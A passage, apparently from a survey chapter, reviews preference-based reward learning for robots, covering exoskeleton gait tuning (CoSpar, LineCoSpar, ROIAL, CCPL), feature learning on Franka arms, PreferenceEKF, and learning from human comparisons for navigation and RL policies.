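The exact belief after an answer has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with a multivariate bell curve centred on the most probable reward for each gait. If the wearer first answers that 13-centimetre steps are better than 10-centimetre steps, the estimated reward at any step length x changes in proportion to k(x, 13) − k(x, 10).

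| Step length (cm) | 8 | 10 | 11.5 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in estimated reward | −0.55 | −0.39 | 0 | +0.39 | +0.55 | +0.22 |

The estimate rises most near 15 centimetres, although the wearer hasn't tried that length. If the wearer later prefers 13 centimetres over 15, the peak moves back towards the middle. A weighted sum couldn't represent a peak there.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, tested the difference on a Fetch arm that played a form of mini-golf, varying only the speed and angle of its shots. Ten people each assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, and the robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were. If the robot models preferences as a weighted sum of speed and angle, the best shot always lies near a corner of the area it can reach, so it can't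 learn to aim for a target in the middle. Extra features, such as the distance to each target, would let it learn this, but someone would have to tell it where the targets are.

Each person answered 15 questions under each of three methods, plus five random test questions, then rated the best shot under each learned reward.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the best shot, 1 to 9 |
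|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by mutual information | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Weighted sum, questions chosen by mutual information | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The first method did significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). People occasionally rated the weighted sum highly, when their favourite target was near the edge. With answers to fifteen random questions, the Gaussian process predicted the test answers no better than the weighted sum, although people rated its best shot higher on average.

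That flexibility requires more data when the simpler model is correct. In simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, the weighted-sum model learned faster when the simulated user's true reward was a weighted sum, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the true reward was curved, the Gaussian process did better. The Gaussian process also needs a small number of features, because adding more makes the computation heavy, and someone still has to choose the features.

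### CoSpar: walking in a gait that might be the best

The questions in the mini-golf experiment were chosen to teach the robot as much as possible, and a bad shot did the person no harm. CoSpar, the program that Tucker and colleagues ran on the Atalante, instead favors gaits that are likely to be good. It uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. It draws a random reward function from its belief, finds the gait that scores highest under that function, and has the wearer walk in it. The chance that it picks a gait is therefore the probability, according to its belief, that the gait is the best one.

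At first the random functions differ greatly, so the wearer tries very different gaits. As the wearer answers more questions, the functions become more alike and the program stays near the wearer's favourite gait, so it never learns much about gaits unlike it. In a simulation with 150 trials, the learned reward had a sharp peak in the right place but was inaccurate elsewhere.

The wearer compares each gait with the one before it, so every gait except the first and last appears in two comparisons. Twenty trials give up to 19 comparisons this way, instead of the 10 they would give in separate pairs. Comparing each gait with several earlier ones would give even more, but Tucker and colleagues found that people had trouble remembering more than two trials at once.

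The wearer can also suggest an improvement after each trial. In the step-length experiment, they could ask for steps 1 or 2 centimetres longer or shorter. The program records the suggested gait as better than the one the wearer has just tried, much as a push on the cup-carrying arm counted as evidence for a better path. Because the wearer hasn't felt the suggested gait, the program can give a suggestion less weight than a comparison.

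In simulations with 100 random reward functions over two settings, suggestions always sped up learning. But the simulated user calculated which change would increase the reward most quickly, whereas a person who has never worn an exoskeleton may not know whether longer steps would feel better.

Three able-bodied people then tried the program on the Atalante, which chose among 15 step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres. Each completed 20 trials and decided when to end each one. After five trials, the program had narrowed the search to a fairly small range. At the end, each person walked in three gaits, which the program had rated best, average and worst, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the program's. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would match one time in six. But the three gaits were meant to feel very different, so the test shows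 that the program distinguished good gaits from bad ones but doesn't show that it found the best step length to the centimetre.

One of the three people also tested the program with two settings at a time, first step length and step duration, then step length and step width. This person's rankings of three gaits again agreed with the rewards the program had learned.

### LineCoSpar: searching along lines

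After each answer, CoSpar updates its estimate of how much the user likes each gait in the library. With 10 values for each setting, two settings give 100 gaits and six give a million. The matrix of correlations between a million gaits has 10¹² entries. In tests, CoSpar became inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this by considering only one line through the space of gaits at a time. LineCoSpar repeats four steps:

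1. It takes the gait with the highest estimated reward so far.
2. It draws a line through that gait in a random direction and marks evenly spaced points along it. Moving along the line usually changes all the settings at once.
3. It updates its belief only about those points and the gaits that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
4. It draws a random reward function from this belief, and the wearer walks in the gait that scores highest under it.

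With 10 points on each line, the program has to consider at most 68 gaits by trial 30, however many settings there are. The search is particularly efficient when preferences have a simple structure, for instance if people who like short steps also like quick ones. In simulations with six settings and a user who made suggestions, LineCoSpar was trying high-scoring gaits after about 20 trials.

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton then tested it. The program varied step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each session took about two hours, half of which was setup. After 30 trials, each wearer compared the program's best gait with four random ones, without being told that the learning phase was over. Four people preferred the learned gait all four times, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once. The learned gait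 won 20 of the 24 comparisons in total, but this doesn't show that it was close to each wearer's ideal.

The wearers' favourite step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, nearly the whole range the program could choose from. Tucker and colleagues looked for a formula to explain these differences. The static measure penalises gaits in which the body's centre of mass moves away from the centre of pressure, the point on the ground where the force on the feet acts. The dynamic measure penalises the distance between the swinging foot and the place where it should land. A third formula combines that distance with three other terms. Tucker's team fitted its weights to five wearers, then tested it on the sixth. The table shows the percentage of each wearer's preferences that each formula predicted correctly.

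| Formula | Wearer 1 | Wearer 2 | Wearer 3 | Wearer 4 | Wearer 5 | Wearer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 75 | 100 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Dynamic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Static | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Tucker and colleagues conclude that the combined and dynamic formulas match the preferences of five wearers, and that the static formula matches those of wearer 5. This conclusion is reasonable for the combined formula, but the dynamic formula was no better than guessing for wearers 3 and 6. Every formula failed for at least one person, which is a good reason to ask each wearer instead of calculating comfort.

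It also makes applying these results to patients risky. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences and name them as the next group to study. Some have little or no feeling in their legs, so they may judge a gait mainly by what happens to their upper body. The suggestions they find easy to make may also differ.

### ROIAL: learning which gaits to avoid

LineCoSpar finds a favourite gait, but designers of new gaits also want to know how comfort varies across the other settings. To learn this, the wearer has to try gaits that are probably not the best, and some may be unpleasant. ROIAL (region of interest active learning), which Bıyık's thesis describes, tries to learn about all the gaits the wearer finds acceptable while avoiding the rest.

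Comparisons alone don't reveal which gaits are acceptable. If every gait's reward dropped by the same amount, the wearer would give the same answers, even though they might now find every gait uncomfortable. ROIAL therefore also asks for an ordinal label, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", after each gait. The labels are ordered, but the wearer doesn't have to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral".

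The program treats the labels as intervals of reward. If b₁ separates bad from neutral and b₂ separates neutral from good, then

P(neutral) = F((b₂ − R) / τ) − F((b₁ − R) / τ)

With b₁ = −1, b₂ = 1 and τ = 1, a wearer labels a gait neutral 68% of the time, bad 16% and good 16% if its reward is 0. If its reward is 2, they label it good 84% of the time and almost never bad.

ROIAL combines the labels and comparisons in one Gaussian process. For each gait, this gives an estimated reward μ and an uncertainty σ, and the program considers only gaits for which

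μ + λσ > b₁

The program uses mutual information to pick the next gait from those still in the search. The engineer sets λ to control how cautious the program is. Suppose a gait has μ = −0.5 and σ = 1. With λ = 1, μ + λσ is 0.5 and the gait stays in the search. With λ = −1, the sum is −1.5 and the program leaves the gait out.

A cautious setting spares the wearer some bad gaits, but it can also exclude gaits that they would have liked. The program can then correct the mistake only through what it learns from similar gaits. No setting can rule out bad gaits entirely, because the program estimates the boundary from the wearer's own labels and starts with very little information about where it is. The rule is for comfort, while the controller and the limits on the gait library are meant to keep the wearer from falling.

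The three wearers in Bıyık's thesis tested a program called ROIAL on the Atalante exoskeleton. The final checks in those trials left out the worst category of gaits.

### Hip exoskeletons: faster questions

Hip exoskeletons that weigh only a few kilograms can change their assistance while the person keeps walking, so each question is much quicker. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked eight healthy people to compare torque profiles, which specify how hard the motors push at each moment of a stride. Six features described each profile: the strength, peak time and build-up time of the push, for both the backward and the forward swing of the leg. For each comparison, the person walked with one profile for 20 seconds, without assistance for 5 and with the other profile for 20. Twelve comparisons took nine minutes of walking,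 plus the time to answer.

Ramella and colleagues used the APReL software and a weighted sum of the six features rather than a Gaussian process. The program chose from only 40 random profiles, since people can't tell very similar ones apart. All eight people ended up with a backward push that peaked close to the earliest time allowed. The researchers note that other studies also found early assistance beneficial. But a weighted sum tends to favour the ends of a range, so the result doesn't show whether people wanted the push as early as possible or just fairly early.

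The participants then compared their preferred profile with altered versions. Most consistently chose the preferred one, but four people did not when the alteration was to how long the push took to build up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about the build-up once the peak has the right strength and timing. The program may also have failed to find the right build-up time for these four. The alterations to the other features were large, such as a change of 2 newton metres within a 3-newton-metre range, so passing the check didn't require a very precise estimate.

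The profiles people chose also wasted less power opposing their movement than the profiles they rejected. This suggests that a physical measurement can sometimes predict preferences, at least on a device that shares the work with the wearer's legs.

Liu and colleagues also optimised six settings of a hip exoskeleton, but with a Gaussian process and 20 comparisons. Their program scores each candidate profile by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, as CRED did for environments. For each question, the program picks one profile using a larger bonus, to explore, and another using a smaller bonus, to make use of what it has learned. Both bonuses shrink over time. The program draws 90% of its candidates from near the profiles it currently rates highly, and the rest at random so that the search doesn't get stuck in one area.

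Five healthy adults who already knew the device used it on a treadmill at three speeds. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes, including a final check in which participants compared the learned profile with random ones. They preferred the learned profile 90.7% of the time, but it is unclear how many choices this percentage is based on, because the paper gives the number of final comparisons as two in one place and five in another. Participants were also less likely to pick the learned profile when the random one was similar, so part of the high score came from random profiles that were easy to reject.

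Liu and colleagues report that walking with the learned settings used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than walking without the exoskeleton. Only two or three people took part in those measurements. The study also tested the exoskeleton with its assistance switched off, but not with a standard assistance profile, which might have reduced energy use by a similar amount. It therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from personal preferences.

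### Reusing answers from another walking speed

In Liu and colleagues' study, the program started again at every speed. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, asked whether answers at one speed could help the program learn preferences at another. Their method, CCPL, uses one Gaussian process for all the conditions and multiplies two correlations:

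k = k(settings) × k(conditions)

The first is high if two assistance profiles are similar, and the second is high if the person used them under similar conditions, such as nearly the same walking speed. An answer at 1.25 metres per second therefore also affects the estimates at 1.0 and 1.5, but less strongly. The person still compares only profiles they have tried in the same condition.

In simulations where preferences changed smoothly from one condition to the next, sharing raised the correlation between the learned and true rewards by an average of 0.12 compared with learning each condition separately. When preferences in different conditions were unrelated, the assumption of smooth changes was wrong, and sharing lowered the correlation by 0.12.

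Baek and colleagues then collected answers from nine healthy adults. Six walked with an ankle exoskeleton at three speeds and tried 101 profiles at each. Six, including three from the first group, lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton under five combinations of load and prior exercise, with 26 trials in each. The participants labelled each profile as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and compared it with the one before. If the label contradicted the comparison, they repeated both until the two were consistent. The data were therefore probably more consistent than answers in everyday use would be.

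The researchers fitted a separate reward to all of a person's answers in each condition and used these rewards as references. The references tended to be similar for nearby conditions. The researchers then gave each method the answers from only five trials per condition and calculated how closely its reward correlated with the reference.

| Method | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each condition | 0.64 | 0.48 |
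| One reward for all conditions | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| CCPL | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The separate method would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match CCPL. CCPL's advantage shrank with more data. By 16 trials, CCPL did slightly worse than the separate method for the elbow, but the separate method by then had more than half of the answers used for the reference.

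The references are estimates from a Gaussian process, so a high correlation doesn't prove that CCPL had found what the person liked. Predicting answers that the program hadn't seen is a better test. CCPL predicted these answers better than the separate method with any number of trials, but with five trials on the elbow, a single reward for all conditions did better than both.

People's answers may also have depended on what they had felt earlier. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong ankle assistance at the wrong moment may have put some participants off strong assistance in general. The comparison between methods was still fair, because they all used the same recorded answers to profiles chosen without regard to the person's preferences. But the researchers haven't yet tested CCPL choosing the profiles itself, in which case its early mistakes would determine what the wearer felt next.

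## A Franka arm: combining demonstrations, corrections and rankings without given features

A Gaussian process lets the reward take almost any shape, but only as a function of features that an engineer has chosen. If a person pushes a robot arm to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and no feature measures the distance to the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to a feature it does have, such as the cup's height. It may then carry later cups at the wrong height and still pass over the laptop.

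In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained neural networks to score the robot's states directly, without given features. Other researchers keep the given features but try to detect when one is missing.

### Detecting a missing feature

A belief over the weights can't by itself show that every candidate is wrong, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and only measure how likely the candidates are relative to each other. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore have the robot estimate the rationality coefficient β, the person's assumed reliability, together with the weights.

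Engineers usually fix β in advance. If the robot estimates it instead, a high estimate means that some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, their behaviour looks random to the robot, and the best estimate of β is close to zero for any set of weights. The weight vector must have a fixed length for this to work, because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities.

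Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with an arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features measure efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β. It inferred the same weights but a somewhat lower β from a real person's less precise demonstration. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance that no feature measured. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

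That calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push during the task. For pushes, the robot uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Suppose the only feature is height, and sideways forces don't affect it. If a person pushes down with 10 newtons and sideways with 1, they waste little effort, and the difference in the formula is 101 − 100 = 1. If they push sideways with 10 newtons and down with 2, the difference is 104 − 4 = 100 and β̂ is a hundred times lower, so they probably weren't trying to change the height.

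The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push. The researchers calibrated this conversion using pushes from people they had told what to correct. The robot then multiplies the usual correction update by p, so a push that the features probably don't explain barely changes the weights.

In one example, the robot had a feature for height but none for tilt, and a person kept correcting it to hold a mug upright. With the usual update, the robot learned a false preference about height and its path began to oscillate. With the new update, the path stayed smooth and the weight on height changed much less, but the robot still didn't learn to hold the mug upright.

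An inefficient push may also come from a clumsy person, so the robot can confuse a missing feature with noise. Bobu and colleagues expect the robot to mistake missing features for noise more often as it gets more features, because some combination of them will usually explain a single push fairly well. The robot would then need many varied inputs to detect that no set of weights explains them all.

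### Teaching the missing feature

If a feature seems to be missing, the robot can ask the person to teach that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced feature traces for this purpose. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and gradually guides it away. The robot assumes the feature's value falls steadily from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end. If a full trace is hard to give, the person can supply other values for the two ends.

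As in FERRET, the method that learned from rearranged objects, a neural network then learns the feature from pairwise comparisons. A single trace of 20 states provides 190 comparisons, because the order of the states determines which one in each pair has the higher value.

A trace teaches the robot what distance from the laptop means, but not how much the person cares about it. The robot still needs corrections or demonstrations to learn that weight, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes traces as a purely supplementary form of feedback. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants were able to teach good features with traces, and the resulting rewards generalised better than those from a network trained directly on the raw state and the known features. But the person has to know which feature is missing and choose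 informative traces. It is reasonable to assume they know the missing feature just after a correction, since people usually know what they were trying to correct.

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz and colleagues instead learned a feature from ordinary comparisons. They kept four hand-coded features in the driving simulator (lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car) and added a fifth, calculated by a small neural network. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 175 questions. The researchers used 100 of each driver's answers to train the network and select the best versions, and the other 75 for testing. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers.

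With hand-coded features alone, the best path was almost the same for nearly every driver, as in the original study of the simulator. With the extra feature, the paths varied, though the researchers didn't ask the drivers whether they preferred their own path. The driver whose predictions didn't improve already had the most accurate hand-coded model, and was the only one whose new best path wasn't safe.

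The engineer's choices still limited what the network could learn. One of its inputs was the distance between the two cars, which doesn't show which car is in front, so the network couldn't represent a preference for being ahead. After the researchers added an input that indicated whether the gap was growing, one driver's feature showed that preference. The program also chose its questions using only the hand-coded features, so it didn't select questions to reveal the missing one.

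### Every input as a choice

Mehta and Losey wanted to let people teach a robot without first naming or demonstrating features. Someone teaching an arm to attach a chair leg might guide it through the whole task, correct the angle of the leg on the next attempt, and later rank several attempts. The robot needs a common way to learn from all three kinds of feedback.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan had proposed one in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They treat every input as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the set contains the trajectories shown. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, and for a correction, every push they could have made. The softmax model then applies to all of them:

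P(choice) = exp(β R(choice)) / Σ exp(β R(option))

where the sum runs over the whole set, and the reward of a push is the reward of the path it leads to. The robot multiplies the probabilities of all the inputs to update its belief. In the version that Mehta and Losey used for comparison, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot already has.

The sum is easy to calculate for two trajectories but not for every possible demonstration. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues approximated it with 1,500 sampled trajectories. Mehta and Losey instead compare each demonstration or correction with slightly altered versions of itself:

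ξ̂ = ξ + Mn

Here ξ is the person's trajectory, ξ̂ is the altered version, n is random noise, and the matrix M spreads the noise smoothly along the path, much as the matrix A spread a push. The robot assumes the person's version is better, since they could have chosen the altered one but didn't.

These comparisons give the network examples of what to score lower. If it received only good trajectories, it could fit them by giving every state the same high score.

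### Training on all three kinds of input

The network gives each state a score between −1 and 1, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its states' scores. For each comparison, training minimises the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of picking the better trajectory. With natural logarithms, this loss is 0.69 if the network gives both trajectories the same reward. It falls to 0.13 if the better one's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. What counts as better and worse depends on the input:

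- for a demonstration, the person's trajectory is better than each altered version of it
- for a correction, the corrected segment is better than both the segment the robot had planned and altered versions of the correction
- for a ranking, each trajectory is better than those the person ranked below it

The robot doesn't compare the top-ranked trajectory with altered versions, because the person may have picked the best of several bad attempts. The total loss is the sum of the three parts. An engineer can give one kind of input more influence by generating more comparisons from it, but Mehta and Losey gave all three equal importance.

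The assumption about altered versions can also mislead the robot. If a person can't reach the far side of a table, all their demonstrations will stop short, and the network will learn to prefer stopping there. Mehta and Losey suggest that rankings could correct this, since the same person can still recognise a path that reaches the other side. They haven't built a method that detects which kind of input is biased.

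### Questions on which the networks disagree

A single trained network gives only one estimate of the reward, but the robot needs a belief over possible rewards to choose its questions. Mehta and Losey therefore train three networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. The networks should give similar estimates where the data determine the reward well. The robot treats them as three equally likely samples from its belief and chooses the question with the highest mutual information.

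| Probability of picking A, by network | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 |

An answer helps the robot decide between the networks only in the third row, where they are confident but disagree. But three networks are a crude substitute for a full belief. If all three make the same mistake, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

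By default, the person gives demonstrations first, then corrections, then rankings. This order follows the earlier argument for collecting passive data before asking questions. The robot retrains the networks after each input.

The robot then turns the learned reward into a motion. Many methods with neural rewards use reinforcement learning for this, but trial and error takes time and could be dangerous next to a person. Mehta and Losey use constrained optimisation instead. A program adjusts the whole trajectory to maximise the average score from the three networks, keeping the start fixed, and also the end if the goal is known. An engineer can add limits on speed or on where the arm may go. Without such limits, the researchers can't guarantee that the learned behaviour will be safe.

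### Six inputs to a Franka arm

In the first simulation, 15 simulated people taught a seven-joint Franka arm to carry coffee close to a table or to avoid passing over a laptop. Each method received six inputs per task. The full method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, and its final path had lower regret than any version that used only one or two kinds of input (p < 0.05).

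Part of this advantage may come from the timing of the feedback. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward, but gave corrections one at a time, in response to what it had learned so far. Versions with corrections but no rankings did better than versions without corrections, and Mehta and Losey attribute this difference to the repeated updates.

The full method also beat three methods that learned without given features: behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions without learning a reward; adversarial inverse reinforcement learning; and a method developed for Atari games that combines demonstrations with preferences. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of reward-rational choice, which had the right features from the start (p = 0.548). That is a good result for a robot that started without them, though it doesn't show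 that the two methods are equally good.

Fifteen people then taught a physical Franka arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person used all four methods that learn without features, again with six inputs each. The unified method had lower regret than the adversarial and Atari methods in all three tasks, but it was significantly better than behaviour cloning only in the task of keeping a distance from the person.

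Participants thought the unified method learned the task better than the other three methods did (p < 0.05). They preferred it to the adversarial and Atari methods for future use, but their preference for it over behaviour cloning was not significant (p = 0.353). Speed may have influenced them, since teaching took about 10 minutes with the unified method or behaviour cloning and more than 15 with the other two.

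Participants didn't find the unified method significantly easier, and their ratings of using several kinds of input didn't differ significantly between methods. The study also didn't test the unified method with only one kind of input, so it supports the method as a whole. The evidence for combining inputs comes from simulated people.

### What given features are worth

Mehta and Losey next simulated 10 people who gave 20 inputs to a six-joint UR10 arm. They compared their unified method with coactive learning, which assumes all the relevant features are given, and with Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which learns missing features from traces. The table shows how the unified method's regret compared with that of the other two methods after all 20 inputs.

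| Task | All features given | One feature missing | No features given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | No significant difference | Lower than FERL, similar to coactive | Lower than both |
| Avoid the laptop | Higher than FERL, similar to coactive | Lower than both | Lower than both |
| Keep the cup upright | Higher than both | Lower than both | Lower than both |

FERL also received 10 traces for each missing feature, which didn't count towards the 20 inputs, but it still did worse than the unified method when features were missing. But when the robot has the right features, learning a reward from scratch can waste inputs on what the engineer could have specified.

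Mehta and Losey compared the unified method with DemPref, which starts from a demonstration and then asks questions, using 500 simulated people whose rewards depended on three features. DemPref did better when it was given all three features. When it was given only two, its regret rose as people answered more questions, because it interpreted every answer as evidence about the features it had. The unified method did better in that case. It also learned faster when it chose questions by mutual information than when it chose them at random.

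The simulated people in all these tests gave inputs that were close to optimal for their true rewards. The networks needed no given features, but they could learn only from what the robot recorded. If the robot's state doesn't include how full a cup is, the robot can't learn to carry full cups more slowly.

### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward

Training several networks is slow when the networks are large or the robot needs many samples of its belief. A full belief over the weights of even a small network is also unwieldy. Two hidden layers of 64 units have 4,096 weights between them, and a multivariate bell curve over those weights alone needs a matrix with almost 17 million entries.

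Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem by letting the weights vary in only a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's weights as

θ = Az + θ\*

where θ\* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A converts those numbers into changes to all the weights. The belief covers only z, so its matrix has 40,000 entries.

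To find useful directions, the program first trains the network on eight answered questions and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. The columns of A are the directions in which the snapshots vary most, and θ\* is the final weights. If no answers are available at the start, the program can use random directions instead, which worked about as well when there were enough of them.

After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. Engineers commonly use Kalman filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here, the hidden quantity is z and the measurement is the person's answer. The filter replaces the curved softmax model with a straight line near the current estimate and then shifts the mean of the belief:

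new mean = old mean + K(answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. The factor K depends on how uncertain the belief is and on how strongly z affects the prediction. That effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of A. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When p is very close to 0 or 1, the answer therefore changes the belief very little, even if it contradicts the prediction. This protects the robot from careless answers but can make it harder to correct a prediction that is confident and wrong.

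The filter needs only the latest answer to update the belief, whereas the methods Zhou and Biyik compared it with retrain on all the answers so far. The program can then draw 100 values of z, convert each into a complete reward network, and calculate the mutual information of possible questions.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and moving through mazes. A program answered 60 questions per task according to the true reward, with some mistakes. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers better than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods (p < 0.001 for each). It did about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of the network's last layer (p = 0.064), but took 12 minutes instead of 780. It was also about five times faster than the ensemble.

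PreferenceEKF did slightly better with questions chosen by mutual information than with random ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.077). Choosing questions helped the ensemble much more (p < 0.001). PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how it learns from answers rather than from which questions it asks.

Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards learned by each method performed similarly, either as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse.

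In a test with recordings from real WidowX arms, PreferenceEKF and the Monte Carlo method again predicted best, but the researchers generated the preferences automatically by ranking successful attempts above failed ones. With crowd-sourced answers on the 12 simulated tasks, no method predicted well, and none benefited from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators differed in their preferences, which PreferenceEKF can't represent because its belief has only one peak.

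## Large learned robot policies: preferences from people and from other models

On the Franka arm, neural networks scored the possible motions, but a planner chose among them. In many recent robots, a neural network chooses the motion too. Such a network is a policy, which takes in what the robot observes and outputs the next action. A vision-language-action policy takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and outputs motor commands. A recent one, π0.6 from the company Physical Intelligence, has nearly five billion weights, compared with the five that the program in the driving simulator had to learn.

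A planner can use a new reward immediately. In the coffee example, the robot switched from path A to path C as soon as an answer shifted its average weights. A policy has no short list of weights to adjust, so an answer affects its behaviour only through further training. With reinforcement learning, the policy has to attempt the task many times and receive a reward for each attempt. The training also pushes the policy towards whatever the reward network scores highly, including behaviour that nobody has judged.

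Engineers usually adapt a large policy to a new task with hundreds of expert demonstrations. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık considers this impractical for ordinary users. Comparisons are easier to give, but he warns that each provides so little information that a robot may need even more comparisons than demonstrations.

### Hundreds of answers about short clips

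Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons, without hand-coded features. While the policy practised to increase its predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice, and the reward network trained on all their answers so far. As on the Franka arm, the network scored every step and learned to predict people's choices from the clips' total scores, using the Bradley–Terry model.

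Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × (softmax probability of A) + 0.05

Under plain softmax, if the network scores A 10 points higher than B and the person carelessly picks B, the training loss is about 10. With the adjustment, the loss can't exceed −ln 0.05 (about 3), so a careless answer distorts the reward less.

With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated control tasks. It did less well on Atari games, even with 5,500 answers per game. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour.

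The reward network needs new answers while the policy learns. In tests with simulated answers, a network trained only on answers collected at the start learned just part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that those answers didn't cover. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. Choosing questions on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed helped less reliably, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

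Later methods aimed to learn from fewer answers. In PEBBLE (2021), by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, the robot explores before anyone answers questions, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. The program also rescores its stored experience whenever the reward changes. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) first trained the reward network on comparisons from other tasks so that it could adapt to a new task more quickly.

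### A robot among pedestrians

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, applied these ideas to a mobile robot that crosses a crowded space. Earlier programs for this task used a hand-written reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and −0.1 + d/2 if the distance d to a person fell below 0.2 metres. This reward ignores everything else that might bother a pedestrian, and a robot can score well while behaving unpleasantly, for example by repeatedly turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions.

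Their method, FAPL, learns the reward in four steps:

1. The researchers steer a simulated robot to its goal with a keyboard 500 times.
2. The robot explores for 3,000 episodes, earning more reward the further its current state is from similar states it has already visited.
3. People compare clips of about 15 seconds from both sources, and a reward network learns from their answers.
4. The program rescores all the stored experience with the new reward and trains the policy on it.

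The demonstrations aren't assumed to be better than what the robot did by itself, so people can mark a clumsy one as worse. Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons. Watching that many pairs of clips at normal speed would take 12.5 hours.

The table shows results from simulations with 15 pedestrians. "Comparisons only" is a version without the demonstrations and exploration, trained on another 1,500 comparisons. SARL and RGL are earlier methods that use the hand-written reward.

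| Method | Fraction of time within 0.3 m of a person | Seconds to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| SARL | 0.251 | 38.7 |
| RGL | 0.474 | 32.7 |
| Comparisons only | 0.061 | 31.9 |
| FAPL | 0.048 | 34.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. But the earlier methods used a hand-written reward that penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, while the test counted anything below 0.3. A simple change to that reward might have closed some of the gap.

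Ten people then walked around a physical robot without knowing which of three methods controlled it: SARL, comparisons only, or FAPL. Those who came close to the robot rated FAPL higher for comfort. One participant found it unsettling that the SARL robot "always stopped immediately". However, to protect the hardware, the researchers had made the robot stop whenever a policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees, and this may have caused some of the stops.

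FAPL learned one reward from ten raters, and different people then walked with the robot. The study shows that comparisons can capture what many pedestrians find comfortable, but not that the robot can adapt to one person.

### Robometer: comparisons without people

A vision-language model can also answer the questions. In RL-VLM-F (2024), the model compares images of the robot's behaviour, and its answers train a reward network for that one task. Bıyık points out that these models learned mainly from images and videos of people, so they have to generalise to robots.

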